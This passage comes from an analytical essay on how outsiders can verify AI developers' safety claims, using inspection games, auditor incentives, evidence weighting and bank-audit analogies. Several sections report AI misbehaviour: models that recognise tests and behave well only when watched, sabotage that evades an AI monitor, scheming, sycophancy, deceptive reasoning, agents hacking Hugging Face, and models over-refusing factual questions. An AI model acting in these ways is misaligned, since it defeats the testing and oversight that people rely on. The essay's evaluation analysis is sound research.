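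Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods could gain from such a commitment. He assumed that the inspected party would attempt at most one violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extended the result to several violations. In both cases, the inspector uses essentially the same inspection probabilities as it would without committing, but the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain and is no worse off. The result holds only if the inspector prefers obedience to a violation, which is not true of every monitor.

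Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly verification also relies on commitment. A lender can confirm a borrower's results only at a cost, and their contract fixes in advance which reports the lender will check. The lender checks reports of poor results, since these reduce what the borrower owes. By the same reasoning, a safety monitor should concentrate on favourable reports, because developers have much less reason to fake unfavourable ones.

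A commitment to carry out checks is hard to keep because, when it works, each check looks pointless. Once developers are honest, the monitor finds no lies, and a legislature looking for savings could reasonably question the monitor's funding. If it cuts the budget, developers again have an incentive to lie. The commitment is therefore more believable if the monitor's funding doesn't depend on what it finds, or if the law requires the checks. Developers also need to know about the commitment. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the inspector as a leader who both announces a strategy and is bound by it.

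Committing to a fixed number of inspections works poorly if developers can count them. Suppose that a developer has four unsafe models to release in a year and is willing to risk one false report, for which the penalty is three times the gain. The monitor can carry out only one inspection, which always detects a false report. Under von Stengel's formulas, the monitor should inspect each of the first three releases with probability 1/7 and the last with probability 4/7. The developer's best response is to stay honest until the inspection has happened and then lie about the next release, which gives it a 43% chance of being able to lie safely. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead specify an overall frequency of inspection and a public randomising device. If the monitor draws lots afresh for each release, a recent inspection doesn't make it safe for a developer to lie about the next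 one.

### Honest mistakes and false alarms

The threat of inspection doesn't deter a developer from making a false report that it believes is true. Suppose developers never lie but sincerely mistake half of their unsafe models for safe ones. About 11% of favourable reports are then false. If a monitor checks 31% of reports and detects 80% of the false reports it checks, an outsider should have 91% confidence in a report that the monitor has not found to be false. Checking every report would raise this to 98%. Random checks may be enough to deter lying, but to find honest mistakes the monitor must check every model that could do serious harm.

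Honest mistakes make the commitment problem easier. In this example, 11% of favourable reports are false even when no developer lies, far above the 2.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. The monitor would therefore check every report without having promised to, which would also deter liars. The same is true whenever developers sincerely misjudge more than about a tenth of their unsafe models. This works only if the monitor can find what the developer missed. If it reruns the developer's own weak tests, it may catch almost none of the honest mistakes.

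Penalties can also affect how often developers make honest mistakes, depending on which false claims are penalised. A developer that is penalised for any false claim has a reason to test its model more thoroughly before making claims about it. If it is penalised only for claims it knew to be false, it may prefer not to find out, which would be the deliberate blindness that Anderljung and colleagues suspected.

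A monitor can also wrongly flag a safe model as unsafe. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. But when most reports are true, most alarms may be false. If a check wrongly flags 5% of safe models, about 71% of the alarms in the original example would be false. If a commitment has stopped developers from lying, and they make no honest mistakes, every alarm is false.

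A monitor should therefore investigate further before anyone imposes a penalty. If it requires a second, independent test to confirm the first, the chance of wrongly condemning a safe model it checks falls from 5% to 0.25%. Detection power also falls, from 0.8 to 0.64, so the monitor has to start by checking 39% of reports instead of 31% to deter lying. Even so, the share of all safe models that it wrongly condemns drops from 1.6% to 0.1%. The second test is worth adding if the two really are independent, but if they share a flaw, it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

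AI monitors need more guidance on auditing with unreliable checks than current theory provides. For example, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives policies for auditing people or firms that respond strategically, but leaves noisy or partial verification for future work.

### When the model itself behaves strategically

An inspection game has two players, but a check of an AI model may add a third, the model itself. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it catches no misbehaviour, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it favours inserting security flaws once it is in use. The argument requires only that the assistant behaves as if it were choosing a strategy, not that it has desires or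 consciousness.

If an assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned assistant would insert flaws in 1% of tasks whether or not it was being tested, then passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests, it can behave well in all of them and misbehave afterwards, so passing would leave the probability at 50%.

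The intermediate case is an assistant that knows it will be tested but cannot tell tests from real use. If it gains nothing from a harmless deployment, its best strategy is to misbehave in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it would insert about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A pass should reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%. The testing catches most misaligned assistants and makes the rest misbehave less often. By the same formula, an assistant that gained even a thousandth as much from a harmless deployment as from a harmful one would behave well throughout. The tests would not reveal its misalignment, but it would do no harm.

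Running more tests may not help if the assistant gets occasional clues about whether it is being tested. If real use often contains an unmistakable sign, such as a detail that no tester could have faked, the assistant can behave well until it sees one, and another thousand tests would be no more informative than the first thousand. If the clues appear in tests instead, the assistant may take their absence as a sign of real use and misbehave in a test that happens to lack them, where the company can catch it.

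Kovařík and colleagues present these as simplified illustrations, and they warn against concluding from them that enough tests will always make an AI system safe. Applied to the inspection game, the illustrations mean that detection power depends on what the AI model can recognise as well as on the monitor's checks, so the monitor cannot treat it as fixed. Fining the developer does not directly give the model a reason to behave differently, although it might lead the developer to build more realistic tests.

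### Paying auditors to deter

Governments may want private auditors to inspect AI companies, but the auditors need a reason to do it well. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) simulated a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies in which each side gradually copies its more successful members. A company that cuts corners develops its product faster but risks a disaster, and an auditor that catches it forces it to slow down. High-quality auditors detect 60% of unsafe companies, and low-quality auditors detect none. Being a high-quality auditor costs 1 unit more per company audited. Companies can tell which auditors are high-quality, but the government cannot. Some companies are safe only when they face a high-quality auditor.

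The simulation compared two ways of paying auditors. One was a bounty, in which the government paid 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor caught. This failed, and in the long run no auditors invested in quality. When good auditors appeared, companies behaved safely, so the auditors had costs but earned no bounties. They stopped investing, and companies became unsafe again. Even if every company were unsafe, a bounty of 1.2 would not cover a good auditor's costs, since catching 60% of them brings in only 0.72 per company. A larger bounty would not solve the problem, because auditors would still earn nothing from companies that behave safely whenever they face a good auditor.

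Although these auditors move first and in full view, they fail as leaders in von Stengel's sense because he requires the inspector to prefer obedience, and an auditor paid by bounty earns more from a violation than from obedience.

The alternative was to pay every auditor 1.2 per company and take the money back if the auditor was later found to have missed an unsafe company. A good auditor then gains 0.2 from a company that it deters, while a poor auditor loses its payment when the company exploits the weak audit to behave unsafely. Many, but not all, auditors invested in quality under this scheme, and unsafe behaviour fell in the cases where society would want companies to be cautious. Some auditors still became complacent when companies were behaving safely, because poor auditors also got paid then.

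The simulation supports paying auditors for deterrence rather than for catching unsafe companies, but it is weaker evidence that this would work for the largest AI developers, because the benefits shrank when the market had around ten companies instead of 50. For the scheme to work, the government must also learn which unsafe companies the auditors missed. A model with a hidden dangerous capability may cause no incident for years, and a poor auditor would keep its fee in the meantime.

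Bova et al. also compared private auditors with a government regulator that had the same 60% detection rate. The regulator did better at preventing unsafe behaviour because it never stopped investing in good methods. But it also slowed many more companies whose risks were low enough that society would have preferred them to go ahead. This excessive caution matters little if the harm to people outside the industry is large.

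### Rules that only compliant developers want to accept

A regulator could also ask developers to stake money on a test result. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider developers who pay a fee to enter a market and choose a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much a developer can earn, up to some maximum, depending on how its model performs in the regulator's test. The regulator aims to design a menu that makes entry profitable for every developer whose model complies with the rules and unprofitable for all others.

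In the simplest case, a licence is worth the maximum if the model passes and nothing if it fails. One of the paper's experiments used a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, so a developer that expects to pass no more than 6% of the time has no reason to enter, because it cannot expect to profit. If 20% of non-compliant models would pass, as with a detection power of 0.8, the fee would have to be at least a fifth of the maximum to deter their developers. Developers reveal what they know by whether they are willing to pay, as workers do through education in Spence's model.

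The paper proves that a menu can separate developers perfectly only if every mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. (There is also a technical condition about models exactly on the boundary.) Many sensible rules don't meet the requirement on mixtures. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests in each of two fields, biology and cybersecurity. One model refuses 70% in biology and 98% in cybersecurity, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random would refuse 84% in each field and satisfy the rule without improving either model.

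Any checklist that a model fails by missing a single item can have this problem. The regulator could treat all mixtures of failing models as failures, but that would exclude some developers who comply with the rule as written. It could instead set a minimum for a weighted average of the scores, but a strong result in biology could then make up for a dangerous one in cybersecurity. Neither option is very attractive when each limit exists to prevent a different disaster.

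In a simulation, a regulator tested a developer's results separately against three prohibited patterns and granted a licence even though the results were an equal mixture of all three. A regulator that also prohibited mixtures did not grant one. In another experiment, the licence for an image classifier designed to rely less on misleading backgrounds grew to its maximum value, while the developer of an ordinary classifier could not recover the licence fee. These experiments show that the method can work when the regulator can measure the relevant property directly. They did not test dangerous capabilities, where a single failure may matter more than average performance. Like other costly signals, the method also does not screen out sincerely overconfident developers.

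## What corroborating evidence adds

Penalties cannot correct sincere mistakes, so outsiders also need corroborating evidence. Suppose 95% of safe models and 19% of unsafe models pass an evaluator's test. A pass is five times as likely if the model is safe, so its likelihood ratio is 5. If an outsider initially gives the model an 80% chance of being safe, the odds of safety are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by 5, giving 20 to 1, or about a 95% chance that the model is safe.

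If the model then passes a second, independent test with the same error rates, the odds that it is safe rise to 100 to 1, or 99%. Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an unsafe model that passes one test is no more likely than any other unsafe model to pass the other, and likewise for safe models. The developer's own report can be one of the pieces. If its misreporting rate is 25%, a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the report and one passed outside test should together raise an outsider's confidence from 80% to almost 99%.

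A failure on this test is stronger evidence than a pass. The test fails 81% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, so a failure is about 16 times as likely if the model is unsafe. An outsider who is 95% confident that a model is safe after one pass should drop to 55% if the model then fails a second, independent test. An extra test is therefore valuable largely because it might contradict the first.

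### Tests that share a flaw

Now suppose that 15% of unsafe models pass both tests for one shared reason. The models may recognise both as tests, or both testers may use the same weak method. Each test still passes 19% of unsafe models overall, so hardly any of the other unsafe models pass both. About 15.2% of unsafe models therefore pass both tests, compared with about 90% of safe ones. This makes safe models only about 5.9 times as likely to pass both, and the outsider's confidence reaches only about 96%.

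More tests with the same flaw would not help, because the same 15% of unsafe models would pass all of them. Even if safe models never failed, no number of these tests could raise the outsider's confidence above 96.4%. A weaker test with different flaws that passed 95% of safe models and as many as 40% of unsafe ones would still add more than a near-copy of the stronger test.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 80% |
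|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5 | 95% |
| Two passes, shared flaw | 5.9 | 96% |
| One pass, plus a pass on a weaker but independent test | 11.9 | 98% |
| Two passes, fully independent | 25 | 99% |

Outsiders seldom know whether two tests share a flaw. Someone who thinks the tests are equally likely to be independent or to share this flaw should give the pair a ratio of about 9.6, which is much closer to the 5.9 for a shared flaw than to the 25 for independent tests.

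Shared flaws are easy to find in AI testing. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user reframes it several times. If three organisations count refusals of single prompts, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one result. One organisation that held long conversations with the model would add more evidence than the other two combined.

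### How each source can fail

An evaluator who reruns a developer's test can expose invented results and mistakes in running it, but not weaknesses in the test itself. Several evaluators are more likely to find such weaknesses if they do different work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes such a division of labour at OpenAI, announced in November 2026. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

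These four organisations are less likely to make the same mistake than four that run the same benchmark. They still depend on OpenAI for access, so anything it leaves out could mislead all of them. Agreement among published reviews is also weaker evidence if the developer can filter them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both companies disputed or qualified that account.

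Incident reports describe what models did outside any test designed to catch them, so they can reveal dangers that every tester overlooked. But someone has to notice an incident and disclose it. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* have yet to be proved, but according to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Before then, OpenAI could have truthfully reported that it knew of no such attack. On 16 September, OpenAI published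 a framework in which it promised to lean towards disclosing incidents even when their significance was uncertain. If it keeps that promise, an absence of reports will become better evidence of safety, but only for the kinds of incident its monitoring can detect.

Data on how people use a model can reveal behaviour that is too rare for testers to find. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. A developer with 100 million conversations would have about 100 examples, if it could recognise them. Usage data is less helpful for judging a release, because most of it arrives afterwards. It also comes from a model with safeguards, so it may reveal little about what the model would do without them, and successful criminals have no reason to report that the model was useful.

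Staff can reveal lies, abandoned tests and overruled warnings that testing the model would not uncover. They may also have grievances, know only part of the story or be bound by confidentiality. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI had cited their communication with outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had fired her over access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's reply that all three had violated policies on sensitive information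 and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But the three also warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, which would matter even if OpenAI's account were entirely correct. If staff would speak out against half of all false safety claims, their silence would be twice as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, and should raise an outsider's confidence in the claim from 80% to 89%. If fear reduced the chance that they would speak out to 10%, their silence would raise it only to 82%.

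Examining a model's internal computations might reveal a problem that the model conceals in behavioural tests, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well may still process the situation differently inside. It is hard to know how often this method works. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams that did not know the objective to investigate. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can measure how often a method finds it, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model. But a method that finds a deliberately trained objective may miss one that arose by accident.

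Nobody can adjust a forecast to fit the outcome if it was published beforehand. Suppose a developer puts the chance that outside testers will find a serious jailbreak within a month at 2%, while a critic puts it at 30%. If the testers find one, the result favours the critic's view by 15 to 1. If they find nothing, it favours the developer's by only 1.4 to 1, so the developer would need about eight months without a find to offset one jailbreak. Forecasts are less useful if the question is vague or if the forecaster can influence the outcome. For example, a developer could make its own forecast come true by giving the testers too little access. Forecasters can also make many forecasts and later mention only the successful ones.

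### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A rival laboratory has the skill to test a model well and a commercial reason to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies included their own models for comparison, and each relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could run the tests.

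Anthropic relied most on an AI agent, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4, that invented situations and played the users. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Opus 4 also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. In other tests, a model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, or had to complete a harmful side task while evading detection by an AI monitor.

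Bowman and colleagues found no egregiously misaligned model, but they saw concerning behaviour in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but less readily. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed excessively with the user. On most tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor, so this finding deserves more weight than the same one from OpenAI would.

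Even so, the result depended on the method. Anthropic used another agent that chose its own lines of attack and audited each model 50 times. In these audits, OpenAI's models were somewhat easier to misuse than Anthropic's, and this time o3 was no better than the Claude models. Someone who had seen only the first agent's results would have been too confident about o3.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, avoided inventing facts, and schemed. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at protecting a password in their instructions. They refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI also put models in 13 scenarios that tempted them to lie, cheat or sabotage, and ran each scenario 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and the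 two companies' models showed almost no difference overall.

The jailbreak results show why outsiders need more than a score, which can mislead them about how models compare. An automatic grader placed Anthropic's Claude models slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's errors. The grader often marked a model down for redirecting a harmful request instead of bluntly refusing, and it made such mistakes more often with the Claude models.

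Both companies had also designed tests around their own models. For one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that human testers had developed against particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well, but OpenAI had expected this because nobody had searched for prompts that worked on Claude. Anthropic put OpenAI's models in a text-only tool setup optimised for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. In the test with the AI monitor, the Claude models were much more successful at subtle sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to a setup that discarded models' hidden reasoning between turns. A rival's tests are therefore likely to have different flaws from the developer's own, which makes them valuable as corroboration, but one flaw is that the rival knows the model less well.

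The exercise could not establish that any of these models was safe to release, because all of them were already public. Each company tested the other's models through the ordinary developer interface and had no access to internal incident records or unreleased versions. Some filters were relaxed for the tests, so the results showed little about the full set of safeguards. Both companies mainly studied how models were inclined to act in artificial situations. They did not estimate how likely real harm was, and both warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August, so the findings did not cover its newest model when they were published.

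Access to reasoning was uneven too. Anthropic could not run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did read some of Claude's reasoning and found it harder to interpret. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this explicitly, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without using the language of deception. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore provide better corroboration for some models than for others.

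The two companies do not appear to have published a second round by mid-November 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that they were still negotiating a legally binding deal under which each would test the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the data. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a podcast's claim that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The relayed podcast claim is weak evidence, and the accounts conflict.

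Ehsan suggests that such a deal might fail because a rival with access could use a model's outputs to train a cheaper imitation, and because a rival's written warning could be used in court against a developer that released its model anyway. Bowman and colleagues said that coordinated exercises take a lot of logistical work. They expected these exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing and thought that publishing test materials for others to use would scale better.

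### Learning from past claims

A record of past claims and outcomes can help outsiders estimate a developer's misreporting rate, but only some outcomes are useful. Suppose outsiders think the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and developers always report safe models as safe. Even a hundred favourable reports on models that really were safe would leave the outsiders' estimate unchanged, because a developer with either rate would have issued the same reports.

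Outsiders learn about the rate from models that turn out to be unsafe. Each time the developer correctly reports that an unsafe model is unsafe, the odds that it has the lower rate rise by a factor of 1.9. After four correct warnings, outsiders should be 93% confident that the rate is 5%. A single false reassurance would then reduce their confidence to 57%. If a developer assesses five models a year and a fifth are unsafe, it would take about four years to give four correct warnings.

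Outsiders can also check a developer's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. If a developer is 95% confident in each of 100 claims and 15 prove false, outsiders should read its next "95%" as about 85%, at least for claims of a similar kind. Developers must state probabilities for this check to work. When Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low", nobody could calculate how wrong the earlier rating had been, because Anthropic had not attached a number to either. Checking calibration also requires a complete list of claims, fixed in advance, and enough time for problems to come to light. Companies often disclose incidents months late, so a developer's recent claims will tend to look more accurate than its older ones.

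Calibration works best for claims that outsiders can settle quickly and often, such as how a model will score when another evaluator tests it, and worst for the claims that matter most, such as those about catastrophic risk. Suppose ten models have each been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe. Even if each had a 10% chance of causing one that year, there would be a 35% chance that none of them would. The record is even less useful for telling small risks apart. If outsiders think the annual risk per model is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, a year without a catastrophe from any of the ten models should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 55%.

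At an annual risk of 1%, it would take about 300 years of use, added up across models, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. The models would have changed greatly long before then. Models from one developer also share training methods and safeguards, so their years without a catastrophe are not fully independent evidence.

Minor incidents happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide a larger sample for testing developers' forecasts. Reuters reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, referred to 80 known incidents when he announced his lawsuit against OpenAI. Outsiders could ask developers to forecast how often such incidents will happen and then score the forecasts. If a developer kept underestimating the number of minor incidents, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its estimates of catastrophic risk. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence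 that those estimates were right, because a model might cause a catastrophe in a way that no minor incident had revealed.

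## How outsiders verify the value of assets

A bank's accounts, like an AI developer's safety assessment, are a report by an interested party. The bank's managers know more about its loans than any outsider does, and they gain if investors think the loans are worth more. But outsiders have had much more practice at checking banks' claims than AI developers' claims, and they usually find out whether a bank's claims were true, because borrowers either repay or default.

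Small errors matter because banks borrow most of the money they lend. The bank below reports assets of 100 and owes 92 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 8 is its equity, which absorbs losses before any lender loses money.

| | As reported | If the assets are worth 5% less |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | 92 | 92 |
| Equity | 8 | 3 |

If a bank's capital cushion is 8% of its assets, overvaluing those assets by 5% hides the loss of more than 60% of the cushion, and overvaluing them by 8% hides the loss of all of it. An outsider who trusts the bank's asset figure only to within 10% therefore does not know whether the bank is solvent.

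### How an auditor tests a reported value

An auditor starts by confirming that the assets exist and that the bank owns them. For a loan, the auditor reads the signed contract, writes directly to the borrower to confirm the balance, and traces repayments into the bank's account. For shares and bonds, the auditor checks with the custodian, the separate firm that holds them.

A bank may have 10,000 loans, so the auditor checks a sample. If 2% of the loans are fictitious, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one, provided that the auditor chooses the sample. Sampling is less good at measuring value. Suppose the auditor revalues the 200 loans and finds that the bank overvalued them by 1% on average, but the error varies widely between loans, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average error across all 10,000 loans could then plausibly be anywhere from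 −0.4% to 2.4%. If all of the example bank's assets were loans like these, a 2.4% overvaluation would wipe out 30% of its equity. Halving the margin of error would take a sample of about 800 loans. A sample drawn from the bank's own list of loans also cannot reveal a debt that the bank left out of its accounts, so the auditor has to look for such debts elsewhere, for example in payments the bank made after the end of the year.

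The best evidence of value is a price that somebody else paid. For a listed share, the auditor looks up the closing price on the date of the accounts. For an office building, a later sale may be enough. If a bank sold the building in February for 20% less than its December valuation, the auditor will want to know what changed. Later sales are weaker evidence about the assets the bank kept, because it may have sold the ones that would fetch a good price.

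When an asset has no market price, the auditor reworks the bank's valuation model, checking its data and assumptions, or builds a separate estimate. An asset expected to pay 10 a year for ten years is worth 67 to a buyer who requires a return of 8% a year, but only 61 to one who requires 10%. Two honest valuers could easily disagree by that amount, which is over 8% of the asset's value.

*AS 2501*, the US standard for auditing estimates, treats fair value measurements as estimates that generally involve subjective assumptions. The standard is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies. In *Audit Focus* (2025), PCAOB staff advise auditors to test an estimate using one or more of several approaches. They also warn that estimates are susceptible to management bias, and that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give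 too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Auditors are less likely to do this if they make their own estimate before seeing management's.

### Quoted prices, observable inputs and the firm's own model

The fair value of an asset is the price its owner would get for it in an orderly sale. Since 2008, the US accounting standard FAS 157 has required firms to sort fair values into three levels, according to the inputs used. Level 1 values are quoted prices for identical assets in an active market, such as the price of a share listed in New York. Level 2 values rely on other observable inputs. For example, a bank might value a rarely traded corporate bond using the yields on similar bonds that trade more often. For Level 3 values, the important inputs are not observable, so the firm relies on its own model and assumptions. A stake in a private company, valued by forecasting the company's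 profits, is usually Level 3.

Song, Thomas and Yi (2010), in *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms*, tested whether investors believe these values. They related US banks' share prices in the first three quarters of 2008 to the assets the banks reported at each level. If investors took the accounts at face value, an extra dollar of assets would add about the same amount to a bank's market value at every level. Investors gave less weight to Level 3 values than to Level 1 or Level 2 values. The gap was smaller at banks with stronger corporate governance, which suggests that investors doubted the figures less where someone could challenge them.

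Distrust may not explain the whole discount. Level 3 assets are also hard to sell, and were especially so in 2008. *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157* (Goh, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that the discount shrank between 2008 and 2011 as markets settled, and that investors priced Level 1 and Level 2 assets lower at banks with less capital. Anyone can check a quoted price, so that second discount probably reflects worries about the bank rather than its valuations.

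Either way, if 10 of the example bank's 100 in assets were Level 3 and investors valued them at 30% less than the bank did, they would think its equity was 5 instead of 8. The hierarchy leaves out most ordinary loans, which banks generally report at the amount owed minus an allowance for expected losses. That allowance is also an estimate, and in 2009 it was the estimate investors most needed to get right.

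### How US supervisors restored belief in 2009

At the end of 2008, the 19 largest US banking companies all reported more capital than regulations required. Investors were not reassured, because they did not know how large the banks' loan losses would be or which banks would suffer them. In February 2009 the government announced a stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part, according to Ben Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, one of the three agencies involved.

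Each bank first estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 under the same two economic scenarios. Supervisors gave the banks ranges of loss rates as a guide, such as 18–20% on credit cards in the worse scenario, and banks needed evidence to depart from them. The supervisors then asked for detailed data on each bank's loans, compared the banks' answers with independent benchmarks and made their own final estimates. Because they examined all 19 banks at once, they could easily spot an implausibly optimistic forecast.

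The Federal Reserve (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, published the results for each bank, although supervisors normally keep examinations confidential. In the worse scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion. This included losses on 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten banks needed more capital. Bank of America was short by $33.9 billion and PNC by $0.6 billion. They had a month to plan how to raise the capital and until early November to raise it. The Treasury offered capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

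The total shortfall was $75 billion, down from $185 billion based on end-of-2008 figures. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the reduction, partly by exchanging preferred shares for common ones. Such an exchange helps a bank absorb losses but brings in no new money.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, measured what investors learned from the stress test. They calculated how each bank's shares had moved with a financial-sector index between mid-2006 and mid-2007, before the crisis, and used this relationship to predict the bank's returns in 2009. The difference between the actual and predicted return is the abnormal return, and a large one suggests that investors learned something new. The table shows average abnormal returns over three days around each announcement for the 18 banks with traded shares.

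| Event in 2009 | Nine banks later found short of capital | Nine banks with enough |
|---|---|---|
| Test announced (10 February) | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Rescue terms explained; Bernanke says no plan to nationalise (23–25 February) | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Method published (24 April) | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Results published (7 May) | +12.8% | +3.1% |

Investors had evidently worked out for themselves which banks were weak. The weak banks' shares had fallen behind in January, and only those banks benefited much from the February reassurance, more than two months before anyone published a shortfall. But investors did not know how large each bank's shortfall was. The weak banks' shares rose on the results because the total shortfall was smaller than the $100–200 billion that analysts had forecast. Once Peristiani and colleagues allowed for the shortfall that investors seemed to expect at each bank, larger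 announced shortfalls went with lower returns.

This analysis covers only 18 banks and infers investors' expectations from how the same shares had moved in February. Weak banks' shares had also probably become more volatile since the calm year on which the study based its predictions, so some of the "abnormal" returns may have been ordinary swings. The study's authors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. Later work supports the general conclusion, though some of it comes from the same institution. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that investors also learned about the tested banks and the industry from later US tests. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* found that rating agencies disagreed less about banks after US results came out.

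*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) concluded that outsiders can see only partly into banks. The table shows that the largest reaction was to the news of how the government would treat weak banks, before it had published anything about their assets. The cost of insuring the weak banks' debt fell relative to that of the others at the same time, which suggests that lenders as well as shareholders were relieved. The stress test informed investors, but much of the recovery in confidence came from the promise of government money.

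### Why European supervisors failed to do the same

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) stress-tested 91 banks the following year. Its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven would fall below the pass mark.

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks found short of capital | 10 | 7 |
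| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Who reviewed the banks' estimates | Joint federal teams | National supervisors, with central cross-checks |
| What happened to banks that fell short | Fixed deadline, with Treasury capital available | Plans agreed with national authorities |

Analysts had thought the shortfall could be as high as €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. Bank of Ireland passed with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks with €352 million, according to the same newspaper's *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. These results soon embarrassed the supervisors, because by late November both banks were waiting for bailouts from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

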